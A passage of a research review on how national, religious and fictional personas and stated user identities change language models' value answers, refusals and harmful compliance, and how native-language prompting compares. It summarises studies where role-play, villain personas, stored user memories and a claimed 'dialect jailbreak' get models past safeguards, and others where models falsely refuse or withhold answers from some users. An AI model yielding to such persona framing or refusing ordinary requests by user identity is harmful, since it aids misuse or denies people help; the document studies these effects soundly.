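On general value questions, personas made models more likely to give usable answers. The ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* gave usable answers 89.7% of the time when the prompt asked for no particular perspective, and 96.6% of the time when it asked in English for a cultural one. More specific perspectives produced more usable answers.

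The likely reason is that the role changes whom the question is about. A chat model asked about its own feelings may reply that it is an AI, because its training as an assistant encourages such disclaimers. If the prompt asks for a Japanese person's perspective, the question is about someone who has feelings, so the disclaimer no longer answers it. The model can draw on what it has learned about Japanese people without claiming feelings of its own.

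This would also explain why identities increased refusals in the labelling tasks. A model doesn't need feelings or a life history to decide whether a text is offensive, so a persona had less of this kind of objection to remove. But naming a Black or Muslim person introduced a new possible reason to refuse, that the request calls for a stereotype. A persona can remove one reason for refusing and add another, so its overall effect depends on which matters more for the request.

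If this is right, a persona should help most with questions about ordinary personal experience and least with questions that link a sensitive identity to a sensitive subject. The abortion survey falls between the two because it asks about feelings, which a persona can supply, but also combines abortion with age, race and religion.

More detailed personas do not always reduce refusals. In the test by Dang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 (3B) declined direct value questions more often when the prompt described the person in detail than when it named only a country, perhaps because the descriptions included views on topics such as abortion.

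### When the identity is the user's

Telling a model who the user is can affect refusals if the model adjusts its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. It cannot remove the "I am an AI" objection, because the model still answers as itself.

In June 2024, a study of Chargers fans by Li and colleagues found that whether GPT-3.5 refused a request could depend on a short biography of the user placed before it. The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users but not for others, such as "How do people cheat on tests?" and requests to argue for a political position. This makes the test sensitive to small differences, but the refusal rates do not apply to ordinary requests. Many of the requests were also not plainly harmless.

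| User | Conservative requests refused | Liberal requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 often seemed to infer a user's politics from other details. The more conservative an American football team's supporters were, the more closely the model's refusal pattern for that team's fans resembled its pattern for openly conservative users (a correlation of 0.42). Among the five Latino biographies, the Cuban American one produced the pattern closest to a conservative user's. This matches real voting patterns, but a single biography is weak evidence about a nationality.

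Politics does not explain all the differences in refusal rates between groups. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans on conservative requests (by 7%), liberal requests (by 10%) and requests for restricted information (by 5%). If the model had merely taken Chargers fans for liberals, it should have refused their liberal requests less often. Some of the differences may also come from the particular biographies used, since two sets of biographies for the same race could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for restricted information.

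Haq and Saldías used a more harmless task, completing sentence fragments taken from Wikipedia. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, and Gemma-3-12B gave only 38 explicit refusals. The other 1,705 replies they counted as refusals were "soft" ones, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The table shows the number of soft refusals for about 2,200 prompts of each kind.

| Identity cue in the prompt | Soft refusals by Gemma |
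|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 16 |
| African American English | 116 |
| "I'm White" or "I'm Singaporean", average of the two | 424 |
| "I'm Black" | 630 |

Much of the increase came from including any biography. Even White and Singaporean users got more than four times as many soft refusals as users who said nothing about themselves. The biographies also described the user as a sales executive, a job unrelated to the fragments, which may have made the prompt look like the incomplete start of a conversation. Asking for the missing part is unhelpful, but it is not much like a safety refusal.

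A Black user got more soft refusals than a White one, even though their biographies were otherwise identical. In the study's statistical model, changing "White" to "Black" raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points, while changing "White" to "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points.

The counts also cast doubt on the "dialect jailbreak" that Haq and Saldías describe, in which dialect gets past a model's safeguards. Prompts in African American English had far fewer soft refusals than prompts with a biography, but slightly more than standard English prompts with no biography. Only Singlish prompts had fewer than those.

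A study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara bears more directly on nationality. It placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 (8B) withheld information more often when the biography described a user who was from outside the United States, had less education or spoke poor English. Because the questions were harmless, these responses are easier to classify as false refusals than those in the Chargers study.

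Few users say where they come from before asking a science question, but a chatbot with memory may have stored this from an earlier conversation. Li and colleagues warn that an identity mentioned once could affect later conversations, as do Haq and Saldías. Users would have no easy way to notice, because they would not see the answers other people received.

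## Do national or religious personas make models comply with harmful requests?

Nobody seems to know yet whether national or religious personas make models comply with harmful requests, because no published experiment appears to separate the effect of a nationality or religion from the effect of adopting any persona. Role-play often makes models more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when the character is a villain, but the studies that showed this mostly used dictators, fictional characters and "a bad person" rather than ordinary Indonesians or Catholics.

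Studies of harm in role-play also tend to treat three different outcomes as one. Suppose a model plays a devout Catholic who opposes divorce.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Voicing a contested view | The persona says that divorce is always wrong |
| Producing demeaning text about a group | The persona writes insults about divorced women |
| Giving practical help with harm | The persona helps a user secretly track a spouse who has left |

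The first is usually what the user asked for, and a persona that couldn't do it would be useless for simulating a survey. The second can be a failure, but it can also be a reasonable request, such as when a novelist needs a bigoted character. The third is the clearest case of harmful compliance, because someone outside the conversation could get hurt. A persona could easily affect one of these without affecting the others. The best-known studies measure the second.

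### Offensive text from ChatGPT in 2023

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 personas and told it to "speak exactly like" each one. They then asked it to say things, mostly bad, about more than a hundred subjects, including countries, religions and professions. They estimated how often the model answered such requests instead of declining, and used Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, to rate the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1.

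| Persona | Chance of answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 52% | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 86% | 0.40 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 |

Giving the model the persona of "a normal person" nearly tripled the chance that it would answer, so part of the increase came from having any role at all. These answers were hardly more toxic than the default ones. The businessperson personas answered half of the requests and were still fairly polite, so the answer rate alone would overstate the harm.

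Answers also tended to be more toxic when the character was supposed to be bad. The researchers asked a related model, text-davinci-003, how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its estimates had a 0.7 correlation with the toxicity of the persona's answers. If the same holds for nationalities, the toxicity of a national persona's answers would depend on what the model associates with the country. Kamruzzaman and Kim found that models described Eastern European countries less favourably than Western ones, so some national personas might produce more offensive text than others, though this is only a guess. The 90 personas included 12 common names from six countries, but the paper's main comparison of persona categories leaves them out.

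The toxicity score does not clearly separate contested views from demeaning text. Deshpande and colleagues cite, as an example of "biased and hurtful commentary", a Steve Jobs persona that calls the European Union a bureaucratic nightmare, as many politicians do. The score also misses almost all practical help with harm, such as polite instructions for committing a crime, because Perspective API detects rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would make people leave a discussion.

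### Chinese models and Chinese social groups

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt-Driven Chinese Large Language Models*, adapted this experiment for Qwen-Turbo, a commercial model from Alibaba. They translated dozens of the earlier personas into Chinese and asked the model for statements about 240 groups in Chinese society, such as Tibetans, Buddhists, people from Shanghai and people with hepatitis B. The requests ranged from "Say something good about" a group to "Say something toxic about" it. They made each request three times and counted a refusal only if the model refused every time.

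They then ran separate logistic regressions for the persona, the group and the wording of the request.

| Change | Coefficient | Odds of refusal multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No persona to most categories of persona | 0 to −1 | 0.37 to 1 |
| No persona to an ancient or early medieval dictator | −1.75 | 0.17 |
| Regional group to group defined by sexual orientation | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Regional group to group defined by disability | 0.77 | 2.2 |
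| "Say something about" to "Say something harmful about" | 4.63 | about 100 |

Every category of persona lowered refusals. If Qwen refused half of a set of requests without a persona, a coefficient of −1 would reduce that to 27%, and −1.75 to 15%. But the wording of the request mattered far more than the persona, so Qwen's refusals still depended on what the user was asking for, even with a persona.

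A later version of the study added three more Chinese models, DeepSeek, Ernie and Hunyuan. Personas mostly lowered refusals in Ernie too, but their effects were weaker in Hunyuan, and the group discussed mattered more than the persona. Qwen could refuse more than 80% of negative requests about groups defined by race or disability, but refused less than 20% of those about groups defined by education. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also breaks down models' responses by nationality and religion, among other traits. A fair test of national personas therefore has to give every persona the same requests about the same groups.

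The persona "a good person" lowered Qwen's refusals more than negative personas such as "a hateful person" did. This is probably because Liu and colleagues defined a refusal as a reply that contains no evaluation of the group. A model playing a good person may praise old people when asked to say something bad about them, and this counts as an answer. The good persona's replies were also slightly less toxic than the default ones, which fits this explanation.

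The number of attempts also affects the refusal rate. When the researchers retried refused requests, up to ten attempts in total, the share that Qwen had never answered fell from 30% to about 15%. They suggest that Qwen became less strict under repeated questioning. However, a single answer removed a request from this share, so the share could only fall, even if Qwen was just as likely to refuse on the tenth attempt as on the first.

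The study's most striking toxicity result is a 60-fold increase for combinations such as "a nasty person" talking about rural people, where the score rose from a default of around 0.01 to 0.72. The typical effect was much smaller. Median toxicity was 1.92 times the default for dictator personas and 1.48 times for all other characters, so the other characters produced roughly half the increase that dictators did. In the four-model version, dictators clearly raised toxicity in Qwen and DeepSeek but barely did so in Hunyuan. Ernie's ratios were high for every kind of persona because its default toxicity was close to zero.

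A few of the personas were national, such as "Victor from France" and "Muhammad from Arabia", but the paper does not discuss their results separately. None of the persona categories was religious, and nationality and religion appear mainly as traits of the people the model talks about. Qwen sometimes answered in Japanese when it played "Kai from Japan". The researchers translated these answers into Chinese before scoring them, so any difference between Kai and Victor could come from the persona, the language or the translation.

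Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model reviews each answer and asks for up to three revisions. They took the 1,000 most toxic answers, ran the same prompts again with a reviewer, and found that typical toxicity fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.1–0.3. Some of this drop would probably have happened without a reviewer, because the answers were selected for being extreme and a second attempt at the same prompt would usually be milder.

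### Unsafe questions in long conversations

Asking personas dangerous questions tests their practical help with harm more directly than asking them for insults. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put such questions to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 (27B). The models played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers generated conversations of more than 100 rounds with each character, then inserted the safe and unsafe questions from *XSTest* at ten points from start to end.

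At the start, the models answered more unsafe questions with a persona than without one, and they also refused more harmless questions, so the personas made them worse at telling the two apart. They answered more unsafe questions in every category except discrimination, so a persona may affect demeaning text and practical help differently.

As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the unsafe questions and approached their usual refusal rates. The personas weakened at the same time. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. But conversations of this length are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models, so most users' conversations would end while the persona is still strong.

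The models refused harmless questions more often as conversations about the character's own life and tastes went on. Fading of the persona does not explain this, because these refusals should have become rarer as the models returned to their defaults. Gemma 3, playing Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series, at first explained how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but refused the same question after 102 rounds. In conversations about ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, these refusals did not rise.

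The examples also show that an answer to an unsafe question is not always harmful. When a user asked Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*, how to "snipe" a local politician, the character took this to mean exposing the politician's lack of connection with voters. The model did not refuse, but it gave no dangerous help. The teenager Juno, asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, refused in character, replying that she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". The researchers used a judge model to detect refusals. Across all their measures, it agreed with a human rater substantially but far from perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

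Personas changed larger models' answers less, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers still changed. None of the models tested is among today's strongest, and the effect could well be smaller in those.

### Roles that raise refusals

A role can also make a model more careful. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote 12 personas for small open models. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a humanities scholar, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. The table gives the average share of harmful requests refused on three safety benchmarks.

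| Model | No persona | Average of 12 personas | Safety expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 60.3% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52.9% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama (8B) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen (7B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest gain came on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get past safeguards, where a detailed description of a safety monitor raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%. The researchers used only 79 of these prompts, so the increase amounts to 14 more refusals. The bare instruction "You are a safety monitor" produced about half that gain. The two DeepSeek-R1 models refused almost nothing with any persona. Hu and colleagues think later training on reasoning examples, which included no safety data, erased the original models' refusals. Personas therefore seem to increase refusals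 only in models that already tend to refuse.

On average, the 12 personas changed refusal rates by less than one percentage point, whereas "a normal person" had a large effect on GPT-3.5. Larger effects may have canceled out in that average, since it includes both the safety monitor and the compliant assistant. The instructions also differed. A description of a mathematician's skills lets the model remain a helpful assistant who knows mathematics, while "speak exactly like" tells it to give up its usual voice. National personas are written in both ways, so whether they affect refusals at all may depend on the wording.

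The higher refusal rates may not be an overall improvement, because the study did not test whether the safety monitor also refused harmless requests more often. Deliberate attacks on safeguards often use role-play, and results from benchmarks of such attacks may not apply to someone who assigns a model a nationality for a survey.

### Harmful requests that seem to fit the user

Information about the user can have a similar effect to a role by making a harmful request look ordinary. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested this with chatbots that stored harmless facts from earlier conversations about users' hobbies, work and plans. In one example, the chatbot remembered that a user liked hiking, interpreted a dangerous request as being about campfires, and gave detailed instructions that it would otherwise have withheld.

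The researchers sent the same harmful requests to five models with and without memories, using five memory systems. A judge model counted an answer as harmful only if it accepted the request and gave details someone could act on, so this measures practical help better than a toxicity score does.

| Model | Harmful answers without memories | With memories (range of five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
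| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Harmful answers became more common in all 25 combinations, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. The range is wide partly because the models started from such different rates. The version without memories, a better control than persona studies usually have, used the same instructions to act as a personal assistant, so the increase did not come from those instructions.

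The topic of the memories mattered more than their number. In a further test, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles, illness or loneliness. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. A user who has often talked about debt seems to have an innocent reason to ask about money, even when asking for help with fraud.

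By this logic, a nationality alone should have little effect, since being Indonesian doesn't explain why someone would want help with fraud. A religion might matter more for requests about religious practices or other faiths. But relevance to the request cannot explain every effect. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* found that GPT-4o and o3-mini responded less safely to Americans with a non-White identity, even though that identity doesn't provide an innocent explanation for an illicit request. Both studies concern the user's identity, not a persona adopted by the model.

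### Separating nationality from role-play

The closest existing experiments each lack one part of the comparison. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used only harmless tasks, and Lu and colleagues used only harmful characters. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power between people. It varies nationality as part of the user's stated identity, not as a persona assigned to the model. Safety tests written for a particular country change the request rather than the model's role.

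A direct test needs at least four conditions. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Harmful requests answered (invented) |
|---|---|
| No persona | 5% |
| Neutral role, such as "an ordinary person" | 12% |
| National role, such as "an ordinary Indonesian" | 13% |
| Villain | 40% |

Comparing only the first and third rows would suggest that an Indonesian persona more than doubled harmful compliance, from 5% to 13%. But seven of those eight percentage points come from playing any role, and only one comes from the nationality. The villain persona shows whether the test can detect an effect at all. If it also produced only 13% compliance, the model might be ignoring its roles, and the small effect of nationality would mean little. In actual experiments, villain personas do tend to have large effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) cites a 2025 finding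 by Tang and colleagues that villainous personas increased harmful outputs by 62%.

Deshpande and colleagues' results on requests to say something offensive cover three of the four rows. The model answered 13% of these requests with no persona, 38% as a normal person and 96% as a bad person. If the researchers had also reported 40% for an ordinary Indonesian, most readers would have compared it with the 13% rather than the 38%.

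The choice of baseline can even reverse a conclusion. Shah and colleagues measured how often 13 small models agreed with users' opinions while playing 275 characters. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. This suggests a way for nationality to matter, since a model that pictures some nationality as especially obliging might go along with more requests. But Llama 3.1 (8B), which had the strongest link between the two, scored an average of only 0.05 for agreement in character, compared with 0.36 without a persona. Its agreeable characters were more compliant than its disagreeable ones, while characters in general were much less compliant than the model itself. (Agreeing with an opinion is also a long way from helping with a crime.)

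An effect as small as the one in the invented example would be hard to detect. If the answers were independent, a researcher using the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 17,000 answers per condition to distinguish 12% from 13%, but only about 250 to distinguish 5% from 12%. Using the same requests in every condition would lower these numbers. The judge model would also have to be very consistent, because the two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas compared differed by about one percentage point when measuring the same model's harmful compliance.

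Personas should also be compared within the same model. In *PowerBench*, models that often refused one type of request tended to refuse the others often too, including the ordinary control requests (correlations of 0.61 to 0.88). Comparing an Indonesian persona in one model with a neutral role in another would therefore mostly show which model is stricter. *PowerBench* found no statistically significant difference between models from Chinese and American developers, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one (odds ratio 2.32, p = 0.067).

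Religious personas need more than a neutral role for comparison. "A devout Muslim" differs from "an ordinary person" in both faith and strength of conviction, and either could change how often a model refuses. Comparing the persona with a devout Christian and a committed atheist would help separate the two. Testing several nationalities is also necessary, because their effects may differ. If an Indonesian persona raised harmful compliance by four points and a Finnish one lowered it by four, the average effect of nationality would be zero, even though the two personas differed by eight points.

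## How does a persona compare with asking in the native language?

On value surveys, telling a model in English to answer as a person from a given country usually works better than asking in that country's language. Doing both is often no better than using the English persona alone. The language of a request can also change whether a model refuses it, but the evidence on this is much less consistent.

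The largest comparison is *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn collected 332,640 answers from ten models between November 2024 and April 2025, pairing each of 11 languages with one country. For each question, they correlated the simulated and real country averages to check whether the simulated countries differed from one another as the real ones do. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together from country to country, and 0 means they are unrelated.

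| Average correlation with real differences | Native language only | Native language and persona | English persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (23 questions) | .23 | .38 | .44 |
| Hofstede's six scores | .10 | .28 | .53 |
| – Individualism | .36 | .59 | .78 |
| – Indulgence | .02 | .35 | .66 |
| – Power distance | −.04 | .26 | .62 |
| – Long-term orientation | .14 | .23 | .38 |
| – Masculinity | −.07 | .06 | .37 |
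| – Uncertainty avoidance | .19 | .18 | .35 |

The prompts in the first column still asked for the perspective of "a human". Without that phrase, models switched between answering as people and answering as AIs. For example, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, because an AI doesn't need any.

A single correlation across 11 countries is imprecise and would have to exceed about .60 to be statistically significant. But the English persona had the highest average for all ten models on both surveys, so the ranking of the three methods is probably not due to chance.

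Simulated answers can correlate highly with people's real answers and still be far from them. People in ten of the countries rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, and the national averages ran from 1.60 in Iran to 9.03 in the Netherlands. The simulated averages, over all models and prompts, ran only from 7.75 to 9.98. The two sets of averages have a correlation of .92, but the models' answers are 4.3 points too high on average.

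### Why adding the language can hurt

Asking in the native language makes the simulated countries differ more, but much of the extra difference has nothing to do with the countries. Suppose that an English persona's answers have a correlation of r with the real ones, and that switching languages adds variation unrelated to either. The new correlation is

r′ = r · σ₁ / σ₂,

where σ₁ is the spread between countries with the English persona and σ₂ is the spread with the persona and the native language together.

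Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measure spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On the Hofstede questions, the spread averaged .15 with the English persona and .24 with both, so the formula predicts that the correlation would fall from .53 to .33. It actually fell to .28. On the World Values Survey, the spread rose from .18 to .20, which predicts a correlation of .40, and the actual correlation is .38. These calculations are rough because the spreads and correlations don't cover exactly the same items, but unrelated variation seems able to explain most of the drop in correlation.

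Some of that variation probably comes from translation. On whether persistent efforts are the surest way to results, the spread was .15 across English personas from different countries and .48 when only the language changed. For the statement that it is not important to know about science in daily life, the spread was .17 across personas and .42 across languages, compared with .22 among real countries. Both items ask how far the respondent agrees with a statement. If a model confused the two ends of the scale in one language, it would give nearly the opposite answer in that language, and this would look like a large cultural difference.

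Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suggest another reason, that models' knowledge of how cultures compare is stored mainly in English. This is plausible, because someone writing in Turkish about Turkey has little need to say how Turks differ from Brazilians. The two explanations could both be true, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

### The pull towards four countries

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn correlated a model's answers to all 23 World Values Survey questions with the answers of people in the target country. This measures how well the model's answers reflect what matters most to people there, rather than how well they rank countries on one question. On average, adding the native language to a persona does not lower the correlation.

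| Target country | Native language only | Native language and persona | English persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | .84 | .88 | .92 |
| United States | .82 | .86 | .87 |
| Germany | .76 | .80 | .85 |
| Japan | .74 | .80 | .74 |
| China | .38 | .53 | .43 |
| Brazil | .36 | .44 | .40 |
| Iran | .30 | .40 | .42 |
| Turkey | .28 | .43 | .32 |
| Egypt | .26 | .41 | .48 |
| India | .25 | .33 | .20 |
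| Russia | .23 | .39 | .46 |
| Average | .47 | .57 | .55 |

Adding the native language to the persona helped for five countries and hurt for five. The largest gains were for India and Turkey, the two countries that the English personas represented worst. For the United States, the last two columns use the same English prompt, so the difference of .01 reflects only variation between runs.

Whatever the prompt, the models' answers tended to resemble those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The gap between these four countries and the rest was much larger than the differences between the three methods. The English-language Indian persona's answers had a correlation of .20 with those of Indians and .72 with those of Americans. Asking the persona in Hindi changed these figures only to .33 and .68. Japan is probably in this group because Japanese people's answers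 to these questions resemble those of people in the other three countries.

The Arab persona was the main exception. In English, its answers correlated at .47 with Americans' and .48 with Egyptians', but .67 with Iranians'. The models moved away from their usual values, but apparently towards a general idea of a religious Middle Eastern country rather than Egypt.

On some questions, neither method changed the models' answers much. For example, in 98% of all answers, the models put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and growth, although more than half of the respondents in Egypt, Japan, Russia and the United States chose the economy.

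The importance of religion is one of the questions on which asking in the native language without a persona works best, but even there it is unreliable. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese, which matches the order of the real averages, 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. However, they averaged about 2.7 in both Turkish and Hindi, while the real averages are 1.52 in Turkey and 1.56 in India. Personas prompted in English came much closer, at 1.69 for Turkey and 1.27 for India. DeepSeek V3 even rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.5) than in Chinese (3.0).

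### English and Chinese compared

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin had already reported this result in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model via Simulation of Synthetic Personas* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 simulate how 7,286 people in 15 countries reacted to persuasive news articles. Naming a person's country brought the simulated reactions closer to the real ones, while using the person's native language made the overall match worse. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so this is mainly of historical interest.

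In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked six models the same Hofstede questions in English and Simplified Chinese. The instructions described "an average person", an average person from the United States, or an average person from China. Luther and Brown simulated 20 respondents for each combination. The table gives the total distance from China's six published scores, so a lower number means a closer match.

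| Model | English, no country | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, no country | Chinese, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 299 | 177 | 234 | 243 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 245 | 171 | 196 | 222 |
| GPT-4 | 128 | 161 | 228 | 230 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 115 | 186 | 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 161 | 89 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 223 | 164 | 213 | 149 |
| Total | 1,350 | 948 | 1,145 | 1,059 |

Asking in Chinese reduced the answers' total distance from China by 15%, and using a Chinese persona in English reduced it by 30%. Combining the two left the answers farther from China than the persona in English did, which suggests that asking in Chinese does more than cue the model to think of China.

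The models differed widely, which the totals don't show. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country, GPT-5 when the prompt was in Chinese and included a Chinese persona, and GPT-4 when the prompt had neither. Adding a Chinese persona to questions written in Chinese moved both DeepSeek models away from China, even though they come from a Chinese company.

These distances depend on the arbitrary constants in Hofstede's formulas, which cancel if we compare differences between personas instead. The table shows these differences for Luther and Brown's published scores, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the effect of language alone, which is the score in Chinese minus the score in English when the prompt names no country.

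| Score | Real China minus US | Chinese minus American persona, in English | Chinese minus American persona, in Chinese | Language alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +40 | +37 | +12 | +6 |
| Individualism | −71 | −44 | −18 | −6 |
| Masculinity | +4 | +29 | +9 | +13 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −16 | +25 | +12 | +13 |
| Long-term orientation | +61 | +3 | −9 | +24 |
| Indulgence | −44 | −48 | −36 | +5 |

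By the measure used earlier for JEV, the personas cover 53% of the real difference between China and the United States when the prompt is in English, but only 21% when it is in Chinese. Language alone covers 14%. JEV's Saudi and American personas also differed less in Arabic than in English. Both studies suggest that a persona has less effect outside English, but together they include only two other languages and seven models, which is limited evidence for a general rule.

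Asking in the native language did better than using personas on one score, long-term orientation. Asking in Chinese made the models more long-term oriented, which is the right direction, while the English personas hardly differed. So the native language can carry some cultural information that a persona misses, though most of this effect came from DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4 shifted in the opposite direction.

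Tests of thinking style and emotion show the same unreliability. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 tasks on which East Asians and Americans tend to differ, in both languages and without a persona. Each model did each task 100 times per language.

| Task | Expected with Chinese prompts | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
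| Blaming a group or situation for a worker's lateness | More | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | More | 10.06 | 10.90 |
| Pairing things by relationship (seagull and sky) rather than category (seagull and dog) | More | 7.10 | 7.04 |
| Wanting to feel excited | Less | 4.12 | 4.52 |
| Wanting to feel calm | More | 4.72 | 4.93 |

The first and fourth results match the human pattern, and the second and fifth reverse it. The third shows no overall effect because the two models differed in opposite directions. ERNIE chose relationships less often in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78). Since each model contributed half of the answers, GPT-4o must have chosen them more often in Chinese (about 8.9) than in English (about 7.3), as expected.

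The two emotion results suggest that asking in English produced more strongly positive answers. ERNIE, asked in English, gave the maximum rating for wanting to feel calm in all 100 runs. The researchers attribute this to training that makes models act as relentlessly positive assistants. If they are right, changing the language can affect how strongly a model adopts this default character, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a cultural difference. The study did not test a national persona, so it cannot show whether one would have done better.

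### The case for relying on language

A test that names the country measures what the model knows. Most people who write to a chatbot in Turkish don't start by saying they live in Turkey, so a test that uses only the language is closer to what users get. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between the two in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. In their opening example, GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" if the question mentions Japan.

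Their benchmark covers names, cities, customs and similar facts in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question has two options, one of them American and the other local. A model might have to guess whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul. (For English, the local option is the American one.) The cue "I live in Turkey" is a stated user identity rather than a persona, so the results may not carry over exactly. The gap is

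gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language without it.

For the four languages other than English, the gap was 7 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o, 27 to 39 for Gemma 2 (9B) and as high as 68 for Aya (8B) in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models generally had smaller gaps. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap, reducing it from 38 points to 21 for Gemma 2 (9B) in Turkish.

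Although the evidence so far supports naming the country, open-ended writing gives a reason to ask in the native language instead. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 texts for each of 24 prompts, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite. Naming the country made the texts more alike and more stereotyped. The increase in similarity was clear in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but in GPT-4o it was small enough to be due to chance.

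### Steering instead of prompting

Veselovsky and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 2 (9B) directly to get local answers without the clichés. They collected prompts where the model chose the local option when the country was named and the other option when it was not. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two cases to get a steering vector. They added a multiple of this vector while the model wrote, much as Dang and colleagues did, using prompts that never named a country.

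The next table shows how often the model chose the local option. The researchers built this vector only from questions about people's names, so the other three rows test whether it works more generally.

| Questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55% | 77% | 91% |
| Cities | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 48% | 62% | 84% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 74% | 80% | 88% |

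When the prompt named no country, the model did little better on the first three sets than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Steering closed about 80% of the remaining gap for cities, 60% for names and 40% for the other two sets.

The researchers also had GPT-4o compare pairs of open-ended texts and choose which was more stereotypical and which was more faithful to the culture. These are the results for Gemma 2 (9B), averaged over the five languages.

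| | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between texts | .33 | .34 | .37 |
| Score for stereotypes | .01 | .15 | .22 |
| Score for faithfulness | .07 | .28 | .19 |

On average, steered texts were nearly as varied as those from prompts that named no country, and they were more faithful and had fewer stereotypes than those from prompts that named the country. But steered French texts were more stereotyped than those from prompts that named France, and steered Turkish texts were less faithful than those from prompts that named Turkey.

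The very low stereotype score in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because a story with no Turkish content can't stereotype Turkey. The faithfulness scores also depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgement. When the researchers steered the model towards Bangladesh and asked about a traditional dance, it described Bharatanatyam and correctly said that it comes from Tamil Nadu in India. When steered towards Turkey, it described the dabke as a dance of the Levant. In these examples, the vector seems to have steered the model towards a region rather than a country, much as the Arab persona did.

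Steering also lowered the model's accuracy by 2 to 4 points on a general knowledge test and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The method requires access to the model's activations, so someone who uses a commercial model through its ordinary interface can't apply it.

### Do refusals depend on the language?

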